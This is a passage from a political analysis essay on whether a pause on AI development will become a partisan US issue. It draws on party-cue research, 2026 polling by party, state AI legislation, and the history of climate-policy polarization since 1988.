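A party that won the public's trust on AI might still have no interest in a pause. Democrats, for example, could act on data centers, electricity bills and jobs without one. Matt Little, a Democratic House candidate in Minnesota, went further than most of his party by proposing a national ban on data center construction, but his proposal still targeted the facilities rather than AI development.

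Republican critics could be satisfied just as easily. Age limits for chatbots would address many of their arguments about families, and state laws would address DeSantis's. Bannon would be harder to satisfy with anything short of a prohibition, because he signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, but he holds no office.

No sitting member of either party appears to have made a halt to training more capable models a central demand. Several politicians have come close:

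- Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would stop data center construction, partly because of AI's dangers.
- El-Sayed would ban superintelligence, but not every system more capable than today's.
- The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, two Democrats and a Republican, would let regulators limit the growth of capabilities.
- Hawley and Blumenthal would make advanced systems pass through federal testing, with no limit on how capable later systems could become.

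Most of these politicians are Democrats or caucus with them, but none of the Democrats speaks for the party. The Republicans are close to the middle of the range. The SAFE AI Act is probably the most useful starting point for campaigners, because regulators could tighten its growth limit without new legislation. A ban on superintelligence is simpler to campaign for but would be much harder to enforce.

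The newsletter Transformer began a series on the 2028 election in December 2026. Along with *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the series includes a Republican essay about winning the AI race safely and a Democratic one about writing rules for AI. Neither essay's title mentions slowing down. The series also includes a poll, headlined as finding that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. If that finding holds up, a candidate in either party could gain by promising a slowdown, though the essays suggest that neither party's regulars have decided to do so.

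### The likeliest outcome

By November 2028, voters will probably associate restraining AI with the Democrats. A reasonable estimate is about 70%, with perhaps a 20% chance that neither party is clearly ahead and 10% for the Republicans. Democrats will control what Congress debates for the next two years, their possible candidates are already competing over the issue, and Trump has taken the opposite side. The Democratic nominee is much less likely to campaign for a halt to developing more capable AI systems, with perhaps a one in ten chance. Too many Democrats want AI investment, and those who don't can win votes with more modest demands.

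These estimates deserve only moderate confidence because opinion on AI changes quickly. In Navigator Research's surveys, Republicans went from evenly divided on AI in September to 54% favorable and 39% unfavorable in early October. Voters who change their minds this quickly could do so again if a new leader took a different position.

The first floor vote on a frontier AI bill in 2027 will help show which party is likely to claim AI risk. If Democrats pass a bill almost alone and Trump vetoes it, AI risk will become a Democratic issue, even if the party doesn't want that. Forty or fifty Republican votes in the House would make it more likely that both parties claim it. A stock market crash could hurt campaigners for a pause even while helping Democrats, since the party would then talk more about bailouts and lost savings than about dangerous systems.

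The presidential primaries could change the estimates more. If a leading Democrat other than Ocasio-Cortez supported a moratorium, the party would be more likely to demand a pause. The estimate for Republicans would change only if Vance endorsed a legal limit on capabilities or lost ground to someone who had, and another religious warning about chatbots would not be enough.

Trump could prove the forecast wrong faster than any candidate could. After a serious AI accident, he could order companies to stop, and many Republican voters would probably accept that order from him even though they would reject it from Sanders. He could also negotiate limits with China and present them as his own deal, which would ease his voters' fear of falling behind other countries.

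## How voters respond when party leaders split

Support for slowing AI now comes from voters in both parties. Whether it would last if their leaders split depends on how voters respond to a *party cue*, a signal from a party's leaders to its voters about which side of an issue is theirs. Trump's post calling the danger a hoax was one such cue. A Democratic nominee who promised a pause would send another, and Republican voters would hear it too.

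### From a leader's statement to a voter's opinion

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) describes in three steps how political messages shape the opinions people report in polls. First, people have to receive a message, and those who follow politics closely are more likely to. They then accept or reject it. People reject messages that conflict with their values or their party, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. When a pollster calls, they answer from whichever accepted ideas come to mind, so recent and often repeated messages have more influence.

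The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they hear it times the chance that they accept it if they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Democratic senator warns about AI. A Republican who follows politics closely has a 90% chance of hearing the warning but only a 10% chance of accepting it, because she knows he is a Democrat, so her chance of being persuaded is 9%. A Republican who ignores politics has a 10% chance of hearing it and an 80% chance of accepting it, which gives 8%. A Republican who follows politics moderately, with a 50% chance of hearing it and a 40% chance of accepting it, is the easiest to persuade, at 20%.

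Attentive voters both hear and accept messages from their own party, so when the parties' leaders disagree, the most attentive Democrats and Republicans should move apart first. Zaller found this pattern in opinion on the Vietnam War. In 1964, when leaders of both parties mostly supported the war, attentive liberals tended to support it too. By 1970, prominent liberals had turned against it and attentive liberals had followed them, while inattentive people had changed much less.

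If AI follows the same course, the first Republicans to turn against a pause will be those who read political news, who are also the most likely to vote in primaries. Republican legislators could then face opposition to a pause well before national polls show much of it.

Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) used repeated surveys of the same people to test whether voters switched to candidates they agreed with or adopted the views of the candidate they already supported. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes, and Al Gore attacked the plan. Voters' opinions of the plan came to match their choice of candidate more closely. Lenz found that this happened mainly because people learned where the candidates stood and then took the position of the one they already preferred, and that few switched candidates over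 the issue.

A Republican who favors a pause will probably not leave her party over it, and may drop the idea once she learns that her candidate opposes it. But Lenz did find that voters judge politicians on performance, such as the state of the economy, so she might blame a president for an AI disaster during his term. That matters for Trump, since 67% of adults already disapproved of his handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll, which the Associated Press reported in October.

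*Issue Evolution* (1989), by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, describes a slower process by which race came to divide the parties. In the 1950s, congressional Republicans were if anything slightly more supportive of civil rights than Democrats, many of whom were southern segregationists. That reversed between the 1958 elections, which brought many northern liberals into Congress, and 1964, when Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the Civil Rights Act. Activists shifted next, and ordinary voters followed over many years, partly as new voters replaced old ones. Eric Schickler's *Racial Realignment* (2016) disputes this order, with evidence that northern Democratic voters and unions had been pushing their party toward civil rights since the 1930s.

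Carmines and Stimson thought most issues never cause a lasting change of this kind, and AI may not either. But campaigners who expect dangerous systems within a few years care more about the early phase, when leaders and activists have taken sides and most voters haven't, than about where the parties stand in 2045.

### Experiments on following a leader

It is usually hard to tell whether voters follow their leader or already agree with him. Trump made this easier to test because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on many of the same issues. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used his statements in a survey soon after he took office. Without mentioning Trump, they asked one group whether it supported a policy, such as a higher minimum wage. They told a second group that Trump supported the liberal position and a third that he supported the conservative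 one.

Republicans moved toward whichever position they believed was Donald Trump's. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and self-described conservatives were especially likely to follow him, even when he took the liberal side. Hearing Trump's position still changed only a minority of answers, and hearing Barack Obama's positions had a weaker effect on Democrats.

People who knew little about politics also followed Trump more than others did, which seems to contradict Zaller. This is probably because the experiment told everyone what Trump thought. Outside a survey, those voters are the last to learn his positions. Many may not yet know his view of AI risk, and they may follow it readily once they do.

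For AI, the experiment suggests that Republican support for a pause depends more on Trump than on conservative principles, and that he could raise it as well as lower it. In *Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023), participants heard speeches for and against immigration by both Obama and Trump, or an actor reading the same words. The speaker's identity had an effect beyond the words only when a leader told his own party something it did not expect. Republicans already expected Trump to favor the AI industry, so another post against a slowdown may change few minds, while an endorsement of limits could change many.

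Cues from the other party can matter too. In Stephen Nicholson's *Polarizing Cues* (2012), a policy lost support among voters who learned that the opposing party's leader backed it. Their own leader's backing did little to persuade them, which conflicts with the size of the Trump effect, though Trump may be an unusual leader. Pause campaigners have more reason to worry about the backlash Nicholson found than about the Trump effect, because they have some influence over whether Democrats adopt their demand and almost none over what Trump posts.

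### Whether arguments still work

A common fear is that Republicans will stop listening to any argument for a pause once Trump has rejected it. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested that fear on 24 policy issues, using 48 short messages containing arguments and evidence. The 4,531 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, each gave opinions on about five issues. For each issue, they either read an argument, learned that their party's leader (Trump or Joe Biden) opposed the argument's position, got both, or got neither.

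The leader's position changed attitudes, often by more than the arguments did, but the arguments worked about as well as they had without it. Suppose 50% of Republicans support a policy when they read nothing, an argument for it adds 4 points, and learning that Trump opposes it takes away 8 (these numbers are also invented). Those who received both would end up at 46% if they weighed the two separately, which is the pattern the results fitted, and at 42% if Trump's opposition made them ignore the argument. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reproduced the main results in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found that they held up under further checks.

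So campaigners have good reason to keep talking to Republicans after Trump has taken a side, though they would start with less support, and a single message would rarely make up for a leader's opposition. The experiment also left out much of what makes a cue powerful, because it presented Trump's and Biden's positions without reasons or friendly commentators. Republicans who hear Trump's view of AI usually also hear that slowing down would help China. And everyone in the experiment read the argument they were assigned, whereas even an open-minded Republican won't be persuaded by the case for a pause if her usual news sources never carry it.

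Campaigners might also be able to weaken party cues. In three survey experiments, partisans followed their party significantly less after learning that lobbyists and donors had influenced its position. Republican voters might react the same way to learning how much AI investors have spent on elections, as might Democrats to learning that Anthropic had funded a group supporting their candidates.

### How AI bills became partisan in the states

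State legislatures had to deal with AI before party leaders had said much about it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studies that period using a survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and four AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022. It identifies four triggers that turn a new issue into a partisan one: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who campaigns for it, and which existing policy area it becomes part of.

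Idaho's 2019 law on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial began as a bill against racial bias. After some legislators denied that the bias existed, the Republican sponsor dropped the requirement that the software be free of bias but kept a rule letting the public inspect how it worked. The legislature passed the bill unanimously. The bail bond industry, which stood to lose business to the software, had helped draft the bill.

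In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions. Colorado's 2021 law on insurance pricing, which required companies to test their own systems for discrimination, passed on a party-line vote.

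The following year, Colorado paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. All six academics who gave evidence supported the bill, while the developers had little help from their customers. Some Republicans who had fought the insurance law, a mild reporting rule, voted for the pause. But the pause restrained the government, which conservatives often want to do anyway, whereas a pause on AI training would restrain companies.

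The survey suggests that a pause would run into trouble over its policy tools. About 65% of legislators thought it was better to start regulating AI than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans preferred formal government regulation to lighter oversight. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of building up government expertise in AI. A pause needs both formal rules and expert inspectors, so it would trigger Republican opposition to those tools even if Democrats never mentioned a pause.

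The danger of losing control of AI is less likely to set off the first trigger because it is a new problem that neither party has owned, though Trump has already compared it with climate change. Campaigners could also recruit industries and workers that AI threatens, as the Idaho sponsor did with bail bondsmen. Tennessee's musicians have already given Marsha Blackburn a reason to defend her state's AI law.

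Jacobson and her colleagues think agreement has been getting harder to reach as developers lobby more effectively and legislators propose stricter tools. Some of their evidence is weak. Only about 2% of the legislators they invited took part, and all four cases were successful bills that passed before ChatGPT came out and did not concern catastrophic risk. Still, the survey shows that years before Trump called the danger a hoax, Republican legislators disliked the tools a pause would need.

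### Opinion on AI by party since 2021

Pew Research Center has the longest series on how Americans feel about AI in daily life. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited in 2021. The share rose to 52% in 2023 and was still 52% in June 2026.

That flat line combines opposite trends in the two parties. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI in 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew (2025). *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found the parties level by June 2025. Concern among Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while concern among Republicans had fallen 9 points since 2023, to 50%. The 2025 tie, which commentators often cite as proof that AI is not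 partisan, looks more like the point where the two trends crossed.

On other questions, Democrats and Republicans have moved in opposite directions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares Pew surveys from 2024 and February 2026. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Trump's return to office could explain that on its own, since people generally trust the government more when their party runs it. It explains less about confidence in companies. The share who doubted that companies would develop AI responsibly rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans.

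The Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks corporate reputations, found a similar change. Axios reports that the gap between the parties grew from 1 point to 12 for OpenAI and also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. But Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, after the company had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Republicans may have been less willing to warm to a company that was fighting their president. That would fit cue theory, though one company is weak evidence.

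Until September 2026, Republicans had mostly become friendlier to AI and its makers without denying that AI was dangerous. A July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. But "somewhat risky" is a weak claim, and YouGov found in September that Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the risks very serious.

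In Politico's September poll of 2,064 adults, 48% thought AI was already good enough and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Harris voters favored a pause by 58% to 28% and Trump voters by 44% to 40% (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). The interviews took place from September 13 to 15, so some respondents answered before Trump's post and most of the others had probably not heard about it.

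In the AP-NORC poll of September 24–28, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, Labow reports. Similar shares of both parties said it was important for the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries. The disagreement about competition matches what Goddard reported from the Politico poll about China.

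| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Anderson and Bishop) | 2023 | 46% | 59% | R +13 |
| Same question | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | D +1 |
| Doubt that companies will develop AI responsibly (Gottfried and colleagues) | 2024 | 59% | 60% | R +1 |
| Same question | Feb. 2026 | 65% | 53% | D +12 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (The Express Tribune) | Sept. 13–15, 2026 | 70%* | 60%* | D +10 |
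| Development should pause (The Express Tribune) | Sept. 13–15, 2026 | 58%* | 44%* | D +14 |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | Sept. 18–21, 2026 | 53% | 29% | D +24 |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | Sept. 24–28, 2026 | 76% | 54% | D +22 |

*Harris voters and Trump voters in 2024.

### Whether sorting has begun

*Sorting*, the process by which voters' opinions come to match their party's, has probably begun on AI. Concern about AI used to be more common among Republicans, but Democrats now express more of it on most questions. The largest gaps in the table come after Trump's post, but the questions differ, so the gaps can't show how much of the difference he caused. Some of the difference existed before the post. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about 80% of voters wanted careful development, and Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to support a slower pace.

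Age may account for part of the change. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 42% to 55%, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Young people lean Democratic, so their fears about entry-level jobs could widen the gap between the parties even if no one were following a leader. Some voters may also have changed parties. Lenz could separate these explanations because he had repeated interviews with the same people, whereas most AI polls question a new sample each time.

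Republicans have also disagreed with Trump on some AI questions for months. In three surveys during 2025, the Institute for Family Studies (2026) found overwhelming opposition in both parties to overriding state AI laws, which Trump wanted to do. Many of the Republicans surveyed may not have known his position, so the surveys did not really test their loyalty to him.

Republican opinion on data centers is harder to explain as voters following their leaders. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that in February and March 2026, 38% of Republicans opposed new data centers in their area and 28% supported them, while 57% of Democrats were opposed. By September, a majority of Republicans were opposed in the UMass poll. The two polls worded their questions differently, but Republicans seem to have moved toward the Democratic position while their president defended the industry. People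 can see a data center and read their electricity bill, but they have no comparable way to check whether a future AI system might escape control, so on that question they are more likely to rely on leaders they trust.

Voters have sorted by party much less on AI risk than on climate change, and a narrow plurality of Trump voters still favored a pause in September. They may not hold that view firmly. 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). If 3 in every 100 Trump voters switched from supporting a pause to opposing one, opponents would outnumber supporters in that group.

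### What a split does to an electorate

Even a large partisan split can leave national support for a pause almost unchanged. Suppose an electorate is 45% Democratic, 45% Republican and 10% independent, and 60% of each group backs a pause. Party leaders then take opposite sides, and support rises to 80% among Democrats but falls to 35% among Republicans and 55% among independents. National support falls only from 60% to about 57%.

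| Group | Share of electorate | Support before | Points toward total | Support after | Points toward total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 45% | 60% | 27 | 80% | 36 |
| Republicans | 45% | 60% | 27 | 35% | 15.75 |
| Independents | 10% | 60% | 6 | 55% | 5.5 |
| Total | 100% | | 60 | | 57.25 |

A newspaper could still report that 57% of voters want a pause, and a drop of less than 3 points might look like polling error. But Republican legislators who once had their party's voters' support for a pause would now find 65% of those voters against it (if everyone who doesn't support it opposes it).

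That opposition would matter most in primaries. Using the same figures, with independents still making up 10% of voters, most voters in a district would oppose a pause only if more than 61% were Republicans. Many Republican members could therefore represent districts that wanted a pause and still risk losing their primaries by voting for one. Winning back 5 points among Republicans would be a good result for a persuasion campaign, but it would raise their support only to 40%.

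In return, a Democratic lawmaker who voted against a pause would be defying 80% of her party's voters instead of 60%. Whether that is worth losing Republican support depends partly on what would happen if Democratic leaders didn't adopt the pause. If Trump opposed it anyway, support might stay at 60% among Democrats but still fall to 35% among Republicans, leaving total support at only about 48%.

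But if much of the Republican decline came from seeing Democrats embrace the idea, as Nicholson's results suggest, Republican support might stay at 50% if Democratic leaders stayed quiet. Total support would then be 55%, slightly lower than after an open split, but Republican legislators would face far less opposition from their own voters. Campaigners could test which case is closer to the truth with a survey experiment. They would tell some Republicans only that Trump opposes a pause, others only that leading Democrats support one, and a third group neither.

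## What polarization did to US climate policy after 1988

Pause campaigners usually look to climate change to judge how a party split affects legislation over twenty years, because experiments can measure how voters react to a single message but not these longer-term effects. In 1988 politicians in both parties promised to act on climate change. By 2010 no Republican senator would support a cap on carbon emissions, and Congress had never passed one. People who oppose tying the pause to one party blame the split. Others think such a costly policy would have failed even without it.

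### Promises from both parties

The NASA scientist James Hansen made global warming a national issue on June 23, 1988, when he testified to a Senate committee. In *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (Hansen, 1988), he said with 99% confidence that the warming of the previous 30 years was a real trend, and with "a high degree of confidence" that the greenhouse effect was causing it. Some later accounts, including Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress*, combined the two statements. Hansen also expected 55 to 70% of Washington's summers in the 1990s to be "hot", meaning as warm as the warmest third of its summers between 1950 and 1980, which people could check for themselves.

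Within weeks, several members of Congress had introduced bills to regulate carbon dioxide. George H. W. Bush, then the Republican nominee for president, visited Lake Erie that August and declared "I am an environmentalist" (Los Angeles Times, *Bush Vows to Start Acid Rain Cutback*). He said that people who felt powerless against the greenhouse effect were forgetting the "White House effect" (Waldman and Hulac 2018, *This is when the GOP turned away from climate policy*). Republican senators such as John Chafee and Robert Stafford also wanted far-reaching action (Columbia Engineering, *Losing Earth*). But none of that year's climate bills became law, according to Grist.

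As president, Bush did more about acid rain than about climate. In 1990 he signed a law that capped sulfur dioxide emissions and let companies trade permits. His chief of staff, John Sununu, ran his own rudimentary climate models and told people the scientists were wrong. A Sierra Club representative called Bush's February 1990 speech "a gross disappointment" because so much of it was about economics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Cautions Against Global Warming Steps That Burden Industry*. Bush resisted specific targets for cutting emissions, and the UN climate convention he signed in 1992, after four years of broad agreement, had no binding limits. The Senate approved it without a roll call.

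### The energy tax and the 95–0 vote

President Bill Clinton proposed an energy tax in February 1993, partly to reduce the deficit. It taxed fuels by their heat content, measured in British thermal units (Btu), rather than their carbon content. Erlandson (1994), in *The BTU Tax Experience*, explains that officials had ruled out a carbon tax because they needed the cooperation of Robert Byrd, a Democratic senator from coal-rich West Virginia. Erlandson, who worked for Friends of the Earth, thought the Btu tax was brilliantly designed. The libertarian magazine Reason disagreed, pointing out in *Taxes* (1993) that oil would be taxed at 60 cents per million Btu while coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric power would all be taxed at 26, and that the government's environmental agency expected pollution to fall by only tenths of a percent.

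The administration exempted ethanol from the tax to please senators from farm states, and other industries asked for the same treatment. Manufacturers organized an alliance of more than 1,000 members against the tax, and the American Petroleum Institute pledged nearly $5 million to defeat it. The House passed the budget that included the tax by 219 to 213. Charles Stenholm, a Texas Democrat, admitted that he had voted yes because he knew the tax would never become law. Democrats had an 11–9 majority on the Senate Finance Committee and the Republicans were solidly opposed, so a single Democrat could stop the bill, and David Boren of oil-producing Oklahoma did. The committee settled for a gasoline tax of 4.3 cents a gallon.

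Republicans won the House in 1994 for the first time in 40 years. Votes for the energy tax hurt Democrats, though so did votes for gun control.

In 1997 Byrd and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, sponsored a resolution on the climate treaty due to be negotiated in Kyoto that December. It said the United States should not sign an agreement that would seriously harm its economy, or one that bound rich countries without setting limits for developing countries in the same period. The Senate adopted it 95–0 on July 25, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*. The resolution was non-binding and had 65 sponsors, according to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997). Vice President Al Gore later flew to Kyoto to rescue the talks, which produced a treaty with no limits for developing countries. Clinton signed the treaty but never sent it to the Senate.

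Polarization can't explain a unanimous vote. Senators of both parties objected to limits that would not bind China or India, and supporters of an AI pause hear a similar objection today. The tally probably overstates opposition to a treaty, since senators who wanted one could also want it to include developing countries. Still, the resolution shows that a demand to bind foreign competitors can unite senators against a treaty before the parties have split on the issue.

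### Three votes on a carbon cap

John McCain, an Arizona Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a national cap on greenhouse gases with tradable permits. The Senate rejected it 43–55 in October 2003. AIP's *Senate Roll Call Vote on Greenhouse Gases Control Amendment* (2003) lists six Republicans in favor and ten Democrats against. McCain expected to win eventually. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Casts Historic Vote on McCain-Lieberman Global Warming Bill* (2003) quotes him as saying, "You can only win by marshaling public opinion."

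Their second attempt did worse, losing 38–60 in June 2005. The new version lost some Democratic votes because it included subsidies for nuclear power, according to Salon's *While world burns, Democrats say no to nukes* (2005). That same day, the Senate passed a resolution endorsing mandatory limits in principle. James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, tried to kill the resolution and lost 44–53, according to *Global Warming* by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group. Democrats and their allies had only 45 seats, so at least eight Republicans must have voted against him.

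Another bill to cap emissions failed in the Senate in June 2008. Its Republican supporters included Senators Susan Collins of Maine and John Sununu of New Hampshire, the son of George H. W. Bush's chief of staff, according to PBS (2008). Both presidential candidates that year, McCain and Barack Obama, said they favored capping emissions.

Democrats won the presidency and large majorities in both chambers that November. Representatives Henry Waxman and Ed Markey then wrote a bill to cut emissions 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% by 2050, according to LCV's *Climate Change and Clean Energy*. The House passed it 219–212 on June 26, 2009. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* shows that eight Republicans voted for it. If they had voted no, the bill would have failed 211–220.

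| Vote | Result | Republicans in favor | Democrats against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, October 2003 (AIP) | 43–55 | 6 of 51 | 10 of 46 |
| Senate, June 2005 (Salon) | 38–60 | 6 | 11 |
| House, June 2009 (ProPublica) | 219–212 | 8 of 176 | 44 of 255 |

In the Senate, one compromise after another failed. Majority leader Harry Reid gave up in July 2010 because no version would come close to 60 votes, according to political scientist Theda Skocpol's *Naming the Problem* (2013). McCain was facing a primary challenge from a conservative radio host and no longer supported a cap. Mike Castle, one of the eight House Republicans, lost his primary for a Delaware Senate seat that September to a candidate backed by the Tea Party, a conservative movement that began after Obama took office.

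### How voters split

Members of Congress divided well before voters did. Skocpol measured the divide with the scores that the League of Conservation Voters gives legislators based on how often they vote its way. Democrats averaged 29 points higher than Republicans in 1990, 63.5 points higher in 2000 and 73.5 points higher in 2010.

Aaron McCright, Chenyang Xiao and Riley Dunlap (2014) used a national survey that had asked since the 1970s whether the government spent too little on the environment. In 1990, more than 70% of each party said it did. Over the next two decades, Democrats' answers hardly changed, while the share of Republicans who agreed fell steeply, as Heninger (2024) summarizes in *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*. Gallup's polls show a similar change. In 1997, Democrats were 15 points more likely than Republicans to think global warming would seriously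 threaten their way of life, and by 2021 the gap was more than 50 points.

The argument over the Kyoto Protocol caused some of the early polarization. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the public debate in late 1997 and found that average opinion had barely changed, but strong Democrats had moved toward the Clinton administration's position and strong Republicans had moved away from it.

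Republican voters still became more concerned about global warming in the mid-2000s, along with everyone else. The share of Americans who worried about it "a great deal" rose from 26% in March 2004 to 41% in March 2007. The rise ended that year. Skocpol cites research by Frederick Mayer, who counted 39 Fox News stories on climate in 2006 and 190 in 2007. The network began treating climate science as a hoax in February 2007, the month Gore's climate documentary won two Academy Awards. Republican skepticism increased sharply around then. Fox probably contributed, although Republican presidential candidates were soon attacking climate policy too.

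Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined many polls into a quarterly index of public concern. According to Skocpol, they found no significant effect from severe weather or science news. What politicians said and did mattered most. Concern fell when Republicans in Congress opposed environmental bills and rose when Democrats warned of the danger.

Since that index doesn't separate Republicans from Democrats, Democratic warnings may have raised the average while repelling Republicans. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula analyzed decades of news coverage in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) and found far more messages from Democratic politicians than from Republican skeptics. Republican voters became more skeptical after the Democratic messages increased, which suggests that many were reacting against Democrats. Such a reaction would be hard to prevent, because journalists quote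 the people who propose bills, and on climate those people were mostly Democrats.

### Whether activists chose the wrong allies

Heninger thinks the split was avoidable. His report *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* (2024), written for the research group AI Impacts, attributes the split to individuals' choices. According to his summary, *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, climate scientists and environmentalists allied with Democrats in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. The energy tax and Kyoto then gave fossil fuel companies an opportunity to ally with Republicans.

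Al Gore had studied under one of the first scientists to research global warming, and as a congressman he led hearings against President Ronald Reagan's cuts to climate research. Environmental groups such as the Sierra Club endorsed the Clinton–Gore ticket in 1992 after mostly staying out of party contests. Heninger says in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* that it would not have been too difficult to find rising Republicans to support as well. As late as 1995, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate skepticism.

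His other evidence that the split was avoidable comes from abroad. In a 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies, the gap between left and right in willingness to change how they lived because of climate change was nearly twice as large in the United States as in any other country. Seven countries had no significant gap, including France and South Korea, where politics is about as partisan overall as in the United States. But being willing to change one's own habits is different from supporting a tax or a cap. Also, six of the seven (France, South Korea, Spain, Japan, Taiwan and Singapore) import nearly all their oil and gas, so their conservative parties had no large domestic industry to defend.

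Heninger also argues that partisanship made environmentalism neither more popular nor more effective. National concern about global warming was about the same in 2021 as in 2001, and Congress passed most of the country's major environmental laws between the 1960s and the 1980s. The comparison is a little unfair to recent activists, because the early laws dealt with visible air and river pollution, and once a strong Clean Air Act existed, there was no need for a second. But nothing in the record suggests that being aligned with one party helped environmentalists in their efforts to pass a carbon cap before 2010.

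Critics of the report say it never shows that the movement's choices mattered, since most of its examples are decisions by Gore and Clinton. They also ask what activists should have done instead, since activists could not have created a Republican equivalent of Gore. They suspect that fossil fuel companies would have found a party to defend them as soon as climate policy threatened their profits, which first happened in the 1990s. Another objection is that Gore may have helped climate policy, because without him perhaps neither party would have proposed serious limits, and he came very close to winning the presidency in 2000.

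That last point is the best argument in the climate story for allying with one party. The alliance may have been a reasonable gamble that failed because Gore lost Florida by a few hundred votes. Even if he had won, though, he would have faced a Senate that had voted 95–0 in 1997 against joining any climate treaty that bound developed countries but not developing ones.

### Industry money and organized doubt

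A rival explanation focuses on the people who opposed limits. Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 and spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions before it disbanded in 2001. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) describes a small group of physicists with Cold War careers who disputed the evidence on climate change, some of whom had earlier disputed the evidence against tobacco.

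Conservative think tanks gave such doubts a wider audience. Skocpol reports that Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman found 141 books published between 1972 and 2005 that disputed the seriousness of environmental problems, and linked 130 of them to conservative think tanks. She also cites Brulle's estimate that environmentalists outspent their opponents over the years. But environmentalists spent most of their money developing solutions, while opponents spent theirs on politics and persuasion.

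These researchers have shown that the campaign was large and deliberate. They have less evidence that it changed Republicans in Congress, because most conservative think tanks published little about climate until 1996 or 1997. By then Republicans had already won the House and moved away from environmental causes. Some think tanks may have supplied arguments to politicians who had already made up their minds.

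Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against the Waxman-Markey bill, according to the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode used stock prices to estimate which firms stood to gain or lose from the bill, then compared their lobbying. Expected winners spent more, but expected losers lobbied more effectively. Meng and Rode calculated that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%, according to EPIC, the energy institute where Rode works. If they are right, the bill would have had only slightly better than even odds without any lobbying.

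### Whether a cap would have failed anyway

Until 1997, opposition within both parties was enough to stop every proposed limit on emissions. Democratic senators defended their states' industries. Robert Byrd ruled out a carbon tax, and David Boren blocked the energy tax. A party with that many internal opponents needed votes from the other party, so polarization became important later, when it made those votes harder to get.

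Democrats held 60 Senate seats at their peak in 2009. About 17% of House Democrats had voted against Waxman-Markey. If the same share of Democratic senators had opposed a cap, supporters would have had about 50 votes and needed about ten of the 40 Republicans to reach 60. In 2003, 12% of Republican senators had voted for a cap, and the same share in 2009 would have been about five. So Republicans would probably have blocked the bill even if they had been no more hostile to a cap than in 2003.

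A Republican party like that of the 1980s might have let the carbon cap pass. Republicans in Congress then voted with the League of Conservation Voters 30 to 40% of the time, a rate that would equal 12 to 16 votes from those 40 senators. But most of those votes were on pollution and conservation, and a carbon cap would have cost industry more. A cap would most likely have been difficult to pass in any period, and polarization probably made it nearly impossible by 2010.

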